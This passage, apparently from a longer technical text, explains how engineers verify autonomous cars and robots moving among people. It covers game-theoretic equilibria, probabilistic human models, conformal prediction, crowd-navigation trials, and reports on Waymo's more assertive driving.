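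In one test, several computers alternated between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each had the goal of exchanging updates again and again. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one computer keeps returning to its clients. This check took about five and a half minutes for six computers and 64 states, but did not finish within two hours for seven computers and 128 states. The two competing tools could not complete the check for more than four computers.

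Another test had two robots swap opposite corners of a grid with randomly placed obstacles. On a 7 × 7 grid, EVE took 49 seconds on average to determine whether the robots avoid each other in some equilibrium. But each robot's goal is only to reach its destination. If the robots collide but still arrive, they have both achieved their goals, so this is an equilibrium too. To rule it out, an engineer has to add collision avoidance to the robots' goals or to the rules that govern their movement.

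These models are tiny compared with the 8.4 million possible states of the Lego forklift. Rational verification with goals in linear temporal logic is also complete for doubly exponential time, and it becomes undecidable with more than two players who have incomplete information. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) identifies easier cases. If each player wants to maximise a long-run average payoff, checking whether a temporal logic property holds in some equilibrium needs only polynomial memory. For properties in the GR(1) form, a linear program gives the answer.

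### A vehicle and a pedestrian

In the simplest version of the market square, one vehicle and one pedestrian compete for the same space. Each can go or yield. The payoffs below are invented, with the vehicle's listed first.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goes | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| Vehicle yields | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

If the pedestrian yields, the vehicle does better by going (0) than by yielding (−2). If the vehicle goes, the pedestrian does better by yielding (−1) than by going (−100). "Vehicle goes, pedestrian yields" is therefore an equilibrium, and "pedestrian goes, vehicle yields" is one too, by the same reasoning. If both yield or both go, either would gain by switching, so neither outcome is an equilibrium.

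Now suppose everyone knows that the vehicle always yields. The pedestrian gets 0 by going and −2 by yielding, so the pedestrian goes. The vehicle loses 1 every time they meet.

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball compares crossing a street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. In his summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he argues that pedestrians will be able to cross "with impunity" once they know that an autonomous car will obey the law and stop, provided it has room to brake.

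The payoffs in the table show how much the fear of a bad driver matters. Let q be the probability that the vehicle fails to yield. The pedestrian's expected payoff is −100q for going and −q − 2(1 − q) = q − 2 for yielding. Going is better if:

−100q > q − 2, or q < 2/101 ≈ 2%

If human drivers fail to yield 10% of the time and automated cars never fail to, pedestrians wait for human drivers but cross in front of automated cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people may not be able to tell which cars are automated. They then have to judge by the mix of traffic, and with these failure rates they start to cross when humans drive fewer than about one car in five.

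The order of moves also favours the pedestrian. If someone steps out in full view of an approaching car, the car gets −100 for driving on and −1 for braking, so it brakes. The equilibrium in which the vehicle goes depends on a threat to keep driving even then, which it would have no reason to carry out. A stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes such threats by requiring every strategy to remain a best reply after any course of events. Fisman and colleagues consider it the most suitable concept for long-running interactions. If the pedestrian moves first and the car can still stop, the only subgame-perfect result is that the pedestrian goes and the vehicle yields. If the car is too close to stop, it has in effect moved first, and the pedestrian has to wait.

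Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres, where more people may walk or cycle instead. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for a passenger, it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give more streets over to pedestrians. Automated cars might also cut in on one another, since each could count on the other to brake. Millard-Ball derives these predictions from a model of incentives and offers them as a thought experiment about a future city.

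The argument weakens the earlier comparison of waiting, creeping and driving on. The creeping car crosses in 90 seconds because shoppers make room for it. If they learn that it always stops, they may no longer make room, and creeping could take as long as waiting. The engineer was using the crossing time to choose the car's rule, but in that case the crossing time itself depends on the rule.

### Games with chance

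A vehicle that is meant to yield may occasionally fail to. Suppose its detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. This is well below the 2% threshold, so every pedestrian still does better by stepping out. But if 120 people step out in front of the vehicle one after another, the probability that it fails to stop for at least one is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%.

PRISM-games extends the PRISM model checker to games in which the players' choices determine the probabilities of what happens next. Gutierrez and colleagues write that it can construct strategies for turn-based games with chance and check long-run averages. It originally did not support equilibria. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) cites version 3.0, which added equilibria and simultaneous moves.

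The two kinds of analysis can produce different probabilities for the square. An engineer can calculate the highest probability of crossing within 120 seconds that the car can guarantee however the shoppers behave, which is zero if they can block the way throughout. Or the engineer can give the shoppers goals of their own and calculate the probability in an equilibrium, which may be much higher if the shoppers would rather get to the stalls than block the car.

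### Players who rank their goals

The payoffs for the vehicle and the pedestrian make a collision 100 times as bad as a short wait. People who object to trading safety against delay at a fixed rate can instead give each player a ranked list of goals. In this game, ranking safety above delay for both players gives the same two equilibria and doesn't require a numerical weight.

In 2022, Zanardi and colleagues studied games in which each player has their own rulebook. They called them posetal games, after "poset", short for partially ordered set. A player's best response is an action they cannot improve on under their rulebook, given what the others do.

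As with a single rulebook, filling gaps in a player's priority order preserves every strict preference. If a player could improve on an action under the old order, they still can under the new one, so filling the gaps can remove equilibria but cannot create any.

The pedestrian game illustrates this if we give the vehicle a third rule, courtesy, which forbids going while a pedestrian is waiting. Safety ranks above both courtesy and delay, which are unranked relative to each other.

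| Vehicle's order below safety | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Courtesy and delay unranked | Vehicle goes; pedestrian goes |
| Delay above courtesy | Vehicle goes; pedestrian goes |
| Courtesy above delay | Pedestrian goes |

In each equilibrium, one player goes and the other yields. If the designer ranks courtesy above avoiding delay, the vehicle prefers to yield even to a pedestrian who is waiting, so the equilibrium in which the vehicle goes disappears. The designer's ranking of the vehicle's own goals therefore also determines what the pedestrian will do.

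*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) applies this framework to vehicles and derives each player's most important measures from legal guidelines. Lower-priority measures, such as comfort, only break ties between actions that are equal on every legal measure.

Vehicles choose among infinitely many trajectories, so a table can't list all their options. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024) developed a method for this case, which they call games of ordered preference. At a busy intersection, for example, drivers have to balance progress against the risk of collision. Each player follows a strict order of priority among their own goals, given what the others do. The method works through the goals one level at a time to derive mathematical conditions that every solution must meet, then solves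 those conditions for all players together.

In experiments, the method reliably found equilibria that strictly respected each player's ranking. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* has a successor, *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference* (2026), which reduces the computation needed by using a system of equations that grows only polynomially with the number of players and levels of priority. The equilibria in the newer paper are local, meaning that no player can do better by changing their trajectory slightly. A car that passes an obstacle on the left could be in a local equilibrium even if it would do better to pass on the right.

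### Unknown goals and mismatched expectations

Bloem and colleagues point out that these methods assume common knowledge of every component's goals and rationality. An autonomous car lacks information about whether the person at the kerb is late for work, waiting for a friend or hoping to film a car being forced to stop.

Despite this uncertainty, the pedestrian game has two equilibria as long as a collision is worse than giving way and a standoff is worse than going first. The equilibria depend only on the order of the payoffs, but the probability at which pedestrians start to go depends on the payoffs' exact values. If a pedestrian counts a collision as −10 instead of −100, the threshold rises from 2% to 18%. Legal guidelines can supply some of the missing goals, although people don't always obey the law.

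To depend less on exact predictions, Bloem and colleagues suggest requiring the system to work for any behaviour that doesn't reduce the other agents' payoffs, not only for the behaviour in the chosen equilibrium. The car would then have to cope with the shopper on either side of it, since both routes lead to the stall.

Having several equilibria is a more serious problem for safety. If the players don't randomise, neither of the two equilibria in the pedestrian game involves a collision, so "no collision" passes the A-Nash test. But if the vehicle and the pedestrian each expect the other to yield, both go and they collide, even though each chose an action that is sensible in one of the equilibria.

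A shared signal can prevent this. A traffic light shows both sides who goes, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. If each side gets to go half the time, each loses 0.5 on average. Without a signal, in one equilibrium each side goes at random with probability 2/101. Each then loses about 2 on average, because they both yield 96% of the time. Published standards can play a similar role among machines. Fisman and colleagues argue that if a standard is an equilibrium, programmers who expect others to follow it have no incentive to write software that departs from it.

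People don't calculate equilibria before crossing a road, and they depart from rational choice in other ways too. Supporters of game-theoretic models can reply that pedestrians don't need to calculate, because regular users of a street can learn from experience which cars stop. This reply is weaker for visitors, small children and anyone who meets an automated car for the first time.

If an autonomous car's safety depends on an equilibrium, a pedestrian's mistake can be fatal. Suppose engineers use rational synthesis to build a car that must get across without a collision, and they model the pedestrian as someone whose only goal is to avoid one. A car that never stops is a valid solution, even though it will hit a pedestrian who trips. The pedestrian's best reply is to keep out of its way, so in equilibrium the car gets across without a collision. Even the non-cooperative version accepts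 this car, because every reply that achieves the pedestrian's goal avoids a collision.

Engineers can exclude this solution by again keeping □(move → clear) unconditional, so that only ◇across depends on the others pursuing their goals. This protects a pedestrian who trips, but it also gives everyone else a reason to step out, because they know the car will stop for them.

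## People and machines as probabilistic models

Finding out how many people step out in front of a car that always stops requires observing them. Many roboticists watch how people move, estimate how likely each action is, and limit the probability of failure under the resulting model.

This lets an engineer specify requirements that no strategy can guarantee against an opponent, such as crossing the five-strip square within 120 seconds. Suppose observers find that the next strip is clear in 10% of the one-second rounds, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The car needs five clear rounds out of 120, and the probability of getting them is 99.4%. If only 5% of rounds are clear, the probability falls to 72%. It is probably lower still if shoppers arrive in groups, because blocked rounds then cluster together.

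### People as noisy choosers

The simplest model of a person is a noisy chooser, who usually takes the best available action but sometimes takes a worse one. The probability of an action a grows exponentially with its value to the person, Q(a), times a parameter β:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / (sum of e^(βQ(b)) over all available actions b)

Suppose a shopper can walk to a stall by a direct path of 10 metres or a detour of 12 metres, and the value of a path is minus its length. The shopper takes the direct path 88% of the time at β = 1, 55% at β = 0.1 and 50% at β = 0.

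Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, object that people's departures from the best choice are often systematic. For example, people overestimate small probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Lowering β doesn't capture this, because it only spreads the choices more evenly. Sun and colleagues instead use cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat a probability p as if it were

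w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, a 1% chance counts as nearly 6%. In the pedestrian game, people step out if the chance that the vehicle fails to yield is below about 2%, so this weighting could make a pedestrian wait when the actual chance is only 1%. On recordings of drivers entering a roundabout, the model predicted who would go first better than a rule based on time to collision. It did about as well as a neural network and needed much less training data.

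### Losing confidence after a surprise

A noisy-choice model also fails when a person wants something the robot doesn't know about. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a way for a robot to detect this while it is moving. They interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model, whereas others usually interpret it as the person's rationality. The robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β. After each step the person takes, it multiplies each probability by how likely the step was under that value of β, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

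Suppose the robot considers only β = 1 and β = 0.1, and starts with equal belief in both. It predicts that the shopper will take the better of two actions with a probability of 72%. If the shopper takes the worse one, the robot's belief in β = 0.1 rises to 79%, because the worse action has a probability of 45% at β = 0.1 but only 12% at β = 1. The predicted probability of the better action then falls to 62%, and to 57% if the shopper takes the worse action again. As the robot's predictions spread out, it must avoid more places. Fisac and colleagues also gradually reduce the weight of old observations, so that the robot can regain confidence.

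The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a small quadcopter. In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal that the quadcopter knew about. In the second, they walked around a coffee spill that it didn't know about. In the third, they went on to a goal missing from its model. The researchers compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

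With a complete model, all three versions performed similarly. Around the coffee spill, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. With the unknown goal, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

The people in the recordings could not respond to the simulated quadcopter, and the method also assumes that they don't react. Fisac and colleagues consider this assumption plausible for small drones that try not to disturb anyone, but it is less plausible for a car.

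They allowed a collision probability of 1%, but their estimate of it is optimistic. To save time, the planner calculates the probability separately for each moment of the flight and uses the highest. A flight with a 1% risk at each of ten moments therefore passes, although its total risk could be as high as 10%. They argue that constant replanning makes up for some of this error.

### Requirements with a probability in them

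In the Markov decision process described earlier for the market square, the noisy-choice formula can supply the probabilities of the shoppers' next steps. The requirement becomes a temporal logic formula with a bound on its probability. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) gives an example in which a robot must reach a "success" state with a probability of at least 0.9. The requirements for the market square could be:

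P≤0.00001 [ ◇ collision ]

P≥0.9 [ ◇[0,120] across ]

A model checker such as PRISM can calculate both probabilities for a given strategy, and the multi-objective queries described earlier can search for a strategy that meets both bounds. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) uses PRISM in this way for people and robots working together. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), PRISM also constructs the safety controller from a model of several hazards and several responses to them. Engineers still have to verify that the executable version of the controller has the properties they proved for the model.

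Data about people rarely cover every situation. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, built a decision process from an existing model of human behaviour and left open the choices that model does not determine. Adding the robot turns this into a two-player game with chance, and PRISM finds the robot's best strategy. The method uses the known probabilities and can plan for the worst case in the choices left open.

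A bound of 1 in 100,000 is hard to check. If the car crosses five strips and each carries the same risk, the risk per strip must be at most 2 in a million. To be 95% confident of this from observation alone, engineers would have to watch about 1.5 million strip crossings without a single collision. In practice, they estimate the risk from the rates of more frequent events, such as people changing direction, and rely on the model to combine these rates correctly.

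### Describing a distribution of scenes

If a scene is too complicated for a model checker, engineers can sample many versions of it and simulate them. In Scenic, a programming language developed at the University of California, Berkeley, they list the objects in a scene and give ranges or probability distributions for their positions, headings and other properties. Engineers can add constraints to exclude unwanted scenes, such as those in which a stall blocks the whole road. They can also give agents behaviours with random details. For example, a shopper might walk towards a stall and stop if the car comes within a randomly chosen distance. Each run of the program produces one concrete scene for a simulator.

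A Scenic program is therefore an environment assumption that people can read and dispute. If 300,000 sampled crossings produce no collision, engineers can be 95% confident that the risk of a collision per crossing is at most 1 in 100,000 under the program's distribution. If the programmer limited walking speeds to between 0.5 and 2 metres per second, the sample included no running children, so the estimate doesn't cover them. The driving benchmark ScenicRules builds on Scenic.

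Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, review 200 models of driver behaviour, which researchers use to predict traffic and to look for weaknesses in a car's software. They stress that drivers differ widely in skill, preferences and style. A model fitted to all drivers' data at once describes an average driver who may not resemble any real one.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) fits a separate model to each driver. It starts with a standard rule for following another car, whose parameters include the driver's preferred speed and smallest acceptable gap. The program tries many combinations of parameters, predicts the driver's next position with each, and keeps more copies of the combinations that predicted well. It also estimates how erratic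 the driver is.

They prefer a rule because models learned purely from data sometimes drive into other cars in situations that are rare in the data. Simulated drivers that follow the rule in its original form can never cause a collision. This makes simulated traffic look realistic most of the time, but a safety test in which all the other drivers follow the rule would underestimate the risk, because some real drivers do cause collisions.

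### Regions built from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that draws a region around a forecast, sized to contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. It works with any forecasting program, however inaccurate, and requires no assumption about how people choose. Engineers need only a record of how wrong earlier forecasts were.

Suppose they have N past errors and want the region to fail with a probability of at most α. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one in position k as the region's radius, where

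k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". With 19 recorded shoppers and α = 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the region is a circle of radius 0.6 metres around the predicted position.

The rule works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ordered list. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, probability of being in the first 18. This requires the past and future errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their probabilities.

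The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 shoppers that engineers might have recorded. About one set in twelve gives a region that contains fewer than 80% of future positions. With 1,000 shoppers, the region usually contains between 88% and 92% of them.

Very small failure probabilities need a lot of data. With eight past errors and α = 10%, k is 9, more than the number of errors, so the rule gives an infinite radius. A failure probability of 10% requires at least nine past errors, and one of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999. The car may need less data than this, because it will not necessarily hit a shopper who leaves the region.

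*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses such regions in a planner for a simulated car at an intersection full of pedestrians. If the car must stay at least d metres from everyone and the regions have radius r, the planner keeps it at least d + r metres from every predicted position. As long as the pedestrians stay inside their regions, the car stays at least d metres from them.

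When a system replans repeatedly, a route that seemed safe at first may be forbidden after the next forecast. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) gives an example with a robot and three pedestrians. An earlier controller classified the robot's destination as safe at the start and unsafe two steps later, which left it without a permitted plan. The paper's controller avoids this. Its prediction regions were also tighter and contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for those of Lindemann and colleagues.

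*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies the method to people working near a robot. The conventional approach, based on the safety standard ISO 13855, assumes a person could move towards the robot at a constant high speed. At the 2 metres per second used in the comparison, the region around each part of the body grows by a metre every half second. With both methods calibrated to 99.99%, the conformal regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller. A sphere that much smaller has about half the radius, so the robot can keep working with people closer to it.

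The same paper estimates how often the system would fail dangerously if someone were always within 10 metres of the robot and in its path for 2.3 minutes of every hour. The estimated rate stayed below one failure per million hours for the conformal versions, but not for a version that assumed errors follow a bell curve. But the test data come from Human3.6M, which contains recordings of actors performing everyday activities with no robot in the room.

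### When people react to the robot

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee if the robot's behaviour changes how people move. Suppose engineers record shoppers around a car that always waits, calculate a radius of 0.6 metres, and then let the car creep forward with that margin. Shoppers who would have walked on may now stop, hurry or step aside, so the old prediction errors and the new ones are no longer exchangeable. Recording the shoppers again gives a new radius, but using it changes how the car drives and therefore how the shoppers move.

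Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tested this in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car but the forecast does not account for the car. With a single calibration, the regions that were supposed to contain the pedestrian's path 90% of the time almost never did. The stated guarantee was therefore false, although leaving the region did not necessarily mean a collision, because the pedestrian was avoiding the car.

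Their solution is to start with a very large radius, record people's reactions, and shrink the radius cautiously. Let r be the current radius, q the radius that the new recordings would justify, and κ a bound on how far people's paths can shift for each metre by which the radius changes. If q is smaller than r, the next radius is:

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

If r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.2 metres. The extra 0.4 metres covers the largest change people could make to their paths in response to the 0.8-metre reduction in radius. In the simulation, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and the regions kept their 90% guarantee throughout. Switching straight to q made coverage drop to near zero in the early rounds.

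In a second simulation with six quadcopters, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, although κ was 0.6 and the proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3. No method led to a collision, including those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to changes in the radius.

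The method assumes that a small change in the car's behaviour changes a pedestrian's path only slightly, within a bound set by κ. People's reactions may have no such bound. In the pedestrian game, people switch abruptly from waiting to going at the 2% threshold, so a slightly more cautious car can produce a completely different path.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly, but they smooth the changes instead of adding a margin for people's reactions. In simulations where agents had to pass one another, they compared this method with a single calibration on the same total number of recordings. In some runs, they also retrained the forecasting program at each recalibration.

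| Agents | Calibration | Positions outside the regions | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (limit 15%) | Once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 3 (limit 10%) | Once | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 11.03% | 1% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

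A single calibration was far too cautious with two agents and far too optimistic with three, so engineers cannot correct for reactions just by slightly enlarging every radius. With two agents, the excess caution sometimes led to a deadlock, but it also prevented all collisions. With three agents, recalibration alone did not converge. It met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the regions started changing again when Binny and Dixit continued. They have not yet tried the method on physical robots.

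Other researchers adjust the regions during the encounter. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025), the robot simulates how people would respond to its plan, recalculates the regions and revises the plan. This approach depends on the simulation having a good model of how people react. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) widens the safety margin when a person becomes harder to predict, but its guarantee covers a single time step. If each step has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the robot takes ten steps a second, the probability of a failure within 120 seconds could be as high as 12%.

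### Habits that drift

People also change for reasons unrelated to the robot's latest plan. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a powered mobility device for children with disabilities. As a child's perception and motor skills develop, the kind and amount of help the child needs change. Someone recovering from surgery changes too. Such drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring, and the device has to detect it from sparse and noisy sensor data.

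*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges this limit for a monitor that raises an alarm when a two-armed robot behaves abnormally. The alarm threshold is set from normal runs and should keep false alarms below a chosen rate. But this guarantee does not strictly hold once the robot is in use, because the operator's behaviour changes, hardware wears and sensors drift.

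One remedy is to rely more on recent data. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) sizes its regions from past observations of the trajectory it is following, without a separate set of recordings. Recent observations are too few to support a very small failure probability, so engineers who want to bound a risk of 1 in 100,000 need old data, which may no longer describe how people behave.

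Some changes in behaviour depend on whom people identify with. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite psychological research on social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to groups. In emergencies, people who feel part of the same group are more likely to help one another. Suppose a robot in a burning building predicts that everyone will take the shortest way out, and a man turns back to help a stranger. A robot that works like Fisac's quadcopter would lower its confidence in that prediction and keep clear of more places, but it could not predict where he was going. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose representing people's social identities so that a robot could anticipate such behaviour, but they leave open how to encode such a psychological state in software.

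## Caution against progress in crowds and on roads

Methods for dealing with other agents differ in how much cooperation they assume. Some rely only on a few written assumptions, and others rely on general respect for the norms of the road. In a crowd, assuming too little cooperation can keep a machine from moving at all, while assuming too much endangers anyone who does not make room.

### Why robots freeze

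Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing-robot problem in 2010. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman explains that a planner classifies every way forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a feasible path usually exists.

This happens because the planner predicts each person's movement separately. Suppose two people are 2 metres apart and the robot is 0.6 metres wide. The robot fits between them as long as the region each person might move into extends less than 0.7 metres into the gap. If these regions grow by 0.35 metres per second, the robot no longer fits in the forecast gap after two seconds, even if both people stay where they are. In a dense crowd, the same happens to every gap.

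More accurate forecasts of individuals do not solve the problem of robots freezing in crowds. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone else will walk. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no room for a robot, but they may make room when one approaches. A forecast that leaves out the robot's influence on people cannot account for this.

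Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the robot and the people together. Their method starts with separate forecasts and multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

1 − α e^(−d/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method penalises closeness. The factor is near 1 when the agents are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they meet. The robot then selects the most probable combination of paths and takes the next step of its own path in that combination.

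In an invented example, a robot and a person approach each other in a passage. Their separate probabilities of going straight on are 95% for the robot, which otherwise takes a detour, and 90% for the person, who otherwise steps aside. If both go straight on, they meet, and the factor is 0.01. Otherwise it is about 1.

| Robot | Person | Separate forecasts | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Straight on | 85.5% | 6% |
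| Straight on | Steps aside | 9.5% | 62% |
| Detour | Straight on | 4.5% | 29% |
| Detour | Steps aside | 0.5% | 3% |

With separate forecasts, the person steps aside with probability 10%, so going straight on has a 90% chance of conflict. In the joint forecast, the most probable outcome is that the robot goes straight on and the person steps aside. If the robot goes straight on, the person now steps aside with probability 92%. That increase comes entirely from the formula, so it is an environment assumption that somebody has to check against what people do.

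### The cafeteria trials

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes a test of the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the space between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Signs at the doors warned of a robot, but nobody told the diners how to behave. The diners barely noticed the first version, so the researchers gave it a frame the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Over about three months, the researchers attempted around 800 runs and completed 488.

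An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Expects cooperation | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | No | 126 | 63% |
| Joint forecast, one destination per person | Yes | 89 | 28% |
| Joint forecast, several possible destinations | Yes | 108 | 19% |

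The planner with separate forecasts often tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, but the robot could not steer precisely enough there, so this caution made it less safe. A simpler planner, which only drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe by design but stopped completely above 0.55 people per square metre. The best joint planner took about as long as a human operator with a remote control at most densities. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all the planners that steered around people failed consistently.

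The totals exaggerate the benefit of expecting cooperation, because the planner with separate forecasts faced denser crowds. Trautman and colleagues also give results by density. If the joint planners had faced the same mix of densities as the planner with separate forecasts, their unsafe rates would have been about 42% and 32% instead of 28% and 19%. The better joint planner would then have had about half the unsafe rate of the planner with separate forecasts, rather than a third. The samples at high densities are small, and the operator's presence probably also influenced the crowd.

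Not everyone cooperated with the robot. One diner noticed that it turned on the spot to look for a way through, and kept moving to stay in front of it.

### Later trials

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, measured how much people cooperate. They analysed 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers from blocks at tables around a 3.5-metre square, while a robot travelled between the same tables at up to 0.3 metres per second.

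Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they predicted people's movements. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The other two, CoHAN and the Human Scene Transformer (HST), predicted that people would help avoid collisions. CoHAN planned the movements of the robot and the people together, while HST had learned from recordings of pedestrians.

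The version that ignored people visited the most tables, and it led to a higher combined output of robot and participants than either cooperative version. In Michigan, CoHAN's predictions were off by 1.51 metres on average, worse than the 1.44 metres from assuming that everyone stands still. In Toulouse, CoHAN's average error was 0.95 metres, compared with 1.25 metres under that assumption.

Stratton and colleagues attribute CoHAN's poor results to the participants' behaviour. They measured each side's share in avoiding a collision. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) illustrates an extended version of this measure with a robot and a person, Alice, heading straight towards each other. If only Alice steps aside, she has 100% of the responsibility, and if both do so equally, each has 50%. In the 2026 trial, an agent scores positively for moving to avoid a collision and negatively for moving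 towards one.

| Site | Robot's weight | Robot's score towards people | People's score towards robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 24.5 kg | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | 226.8 kg | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites, people did less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them. In Michigan they reached around it for their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck beside a table. People may have been more careful around the heavier robot, but the sites also differed in other ways, such as the participants' ages.

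These results are consistent with the cafeteria trials. Diners could make room for a robot passing through, while the 2026 participants had work to do at the tables the robot was visiting. Together, the trials suggest that a planner should expect some cooperation from people, but not an equal share. The results for HST give some support for learning that share from data. People felt less discomfort around the HST version than around the version that ignored them, and they moved more smoothly around it than around the two simplest versions that took account of people.

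A robot's progress also had drawbacks for the people around it. At both sites, participants walked faster when the robot took a less direct path. In Toulouse, they were less comfortable when it moved faster and more directly. A specification that measures only the robot's progress leaves out these effects.

Papers from 2026 report successful field tests in real crowds, but the tests are hard to compare. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that joined the flow of visitors in a science museum on a holiday, often with about 10 people around it, without colliding or freezing. For safety, the robot moved on its own only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making way for the supervisor. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports tests in a gym, a subway station and a shopping mall. In the gym, people frequently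 blocked the robot's path, and it turned to let them pass. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities, so it is unclear whether the methods would work in denser crowds than those tested.

### From deference to assertiveness

Driverless taxis face the same problem at higher speeds. At an American four-way stop, drivers take turns, and when two arrive together, the more assertive one usually goes first. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that Alphabet's Waymo taxis used to let the other driver go every time. A car that always yields has to wait until another driver leaves it a turn.

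Waymo made its cars less cautious in 2025. In June, SFist (2025) reported that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as human drivers often do, although this is technically against the rules. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

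Waymo had to balance deferring to others against keeping traffic moving, and it shifted towards keeping traffic moving. This also changed the assumptions behind the cars' driving, since a car that pulls away as soon as a pedestrian has passed in front of it relies on the pedestrian not turning back. The change is consistent with Millard-Ball's argument that people will take advantage of cars that always yield, but it does not show that people had been doing so, because ordinary traffic can also hold up a very polite driver.

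Waymo told Bindley that it does not intend its cars to bend the rules, but police in San Bruno stopped one after an illegal U-turn. The turn could have been an unrelated fault, so it is weak evidence about the effects of assertiveness.

### Stopped at dead traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

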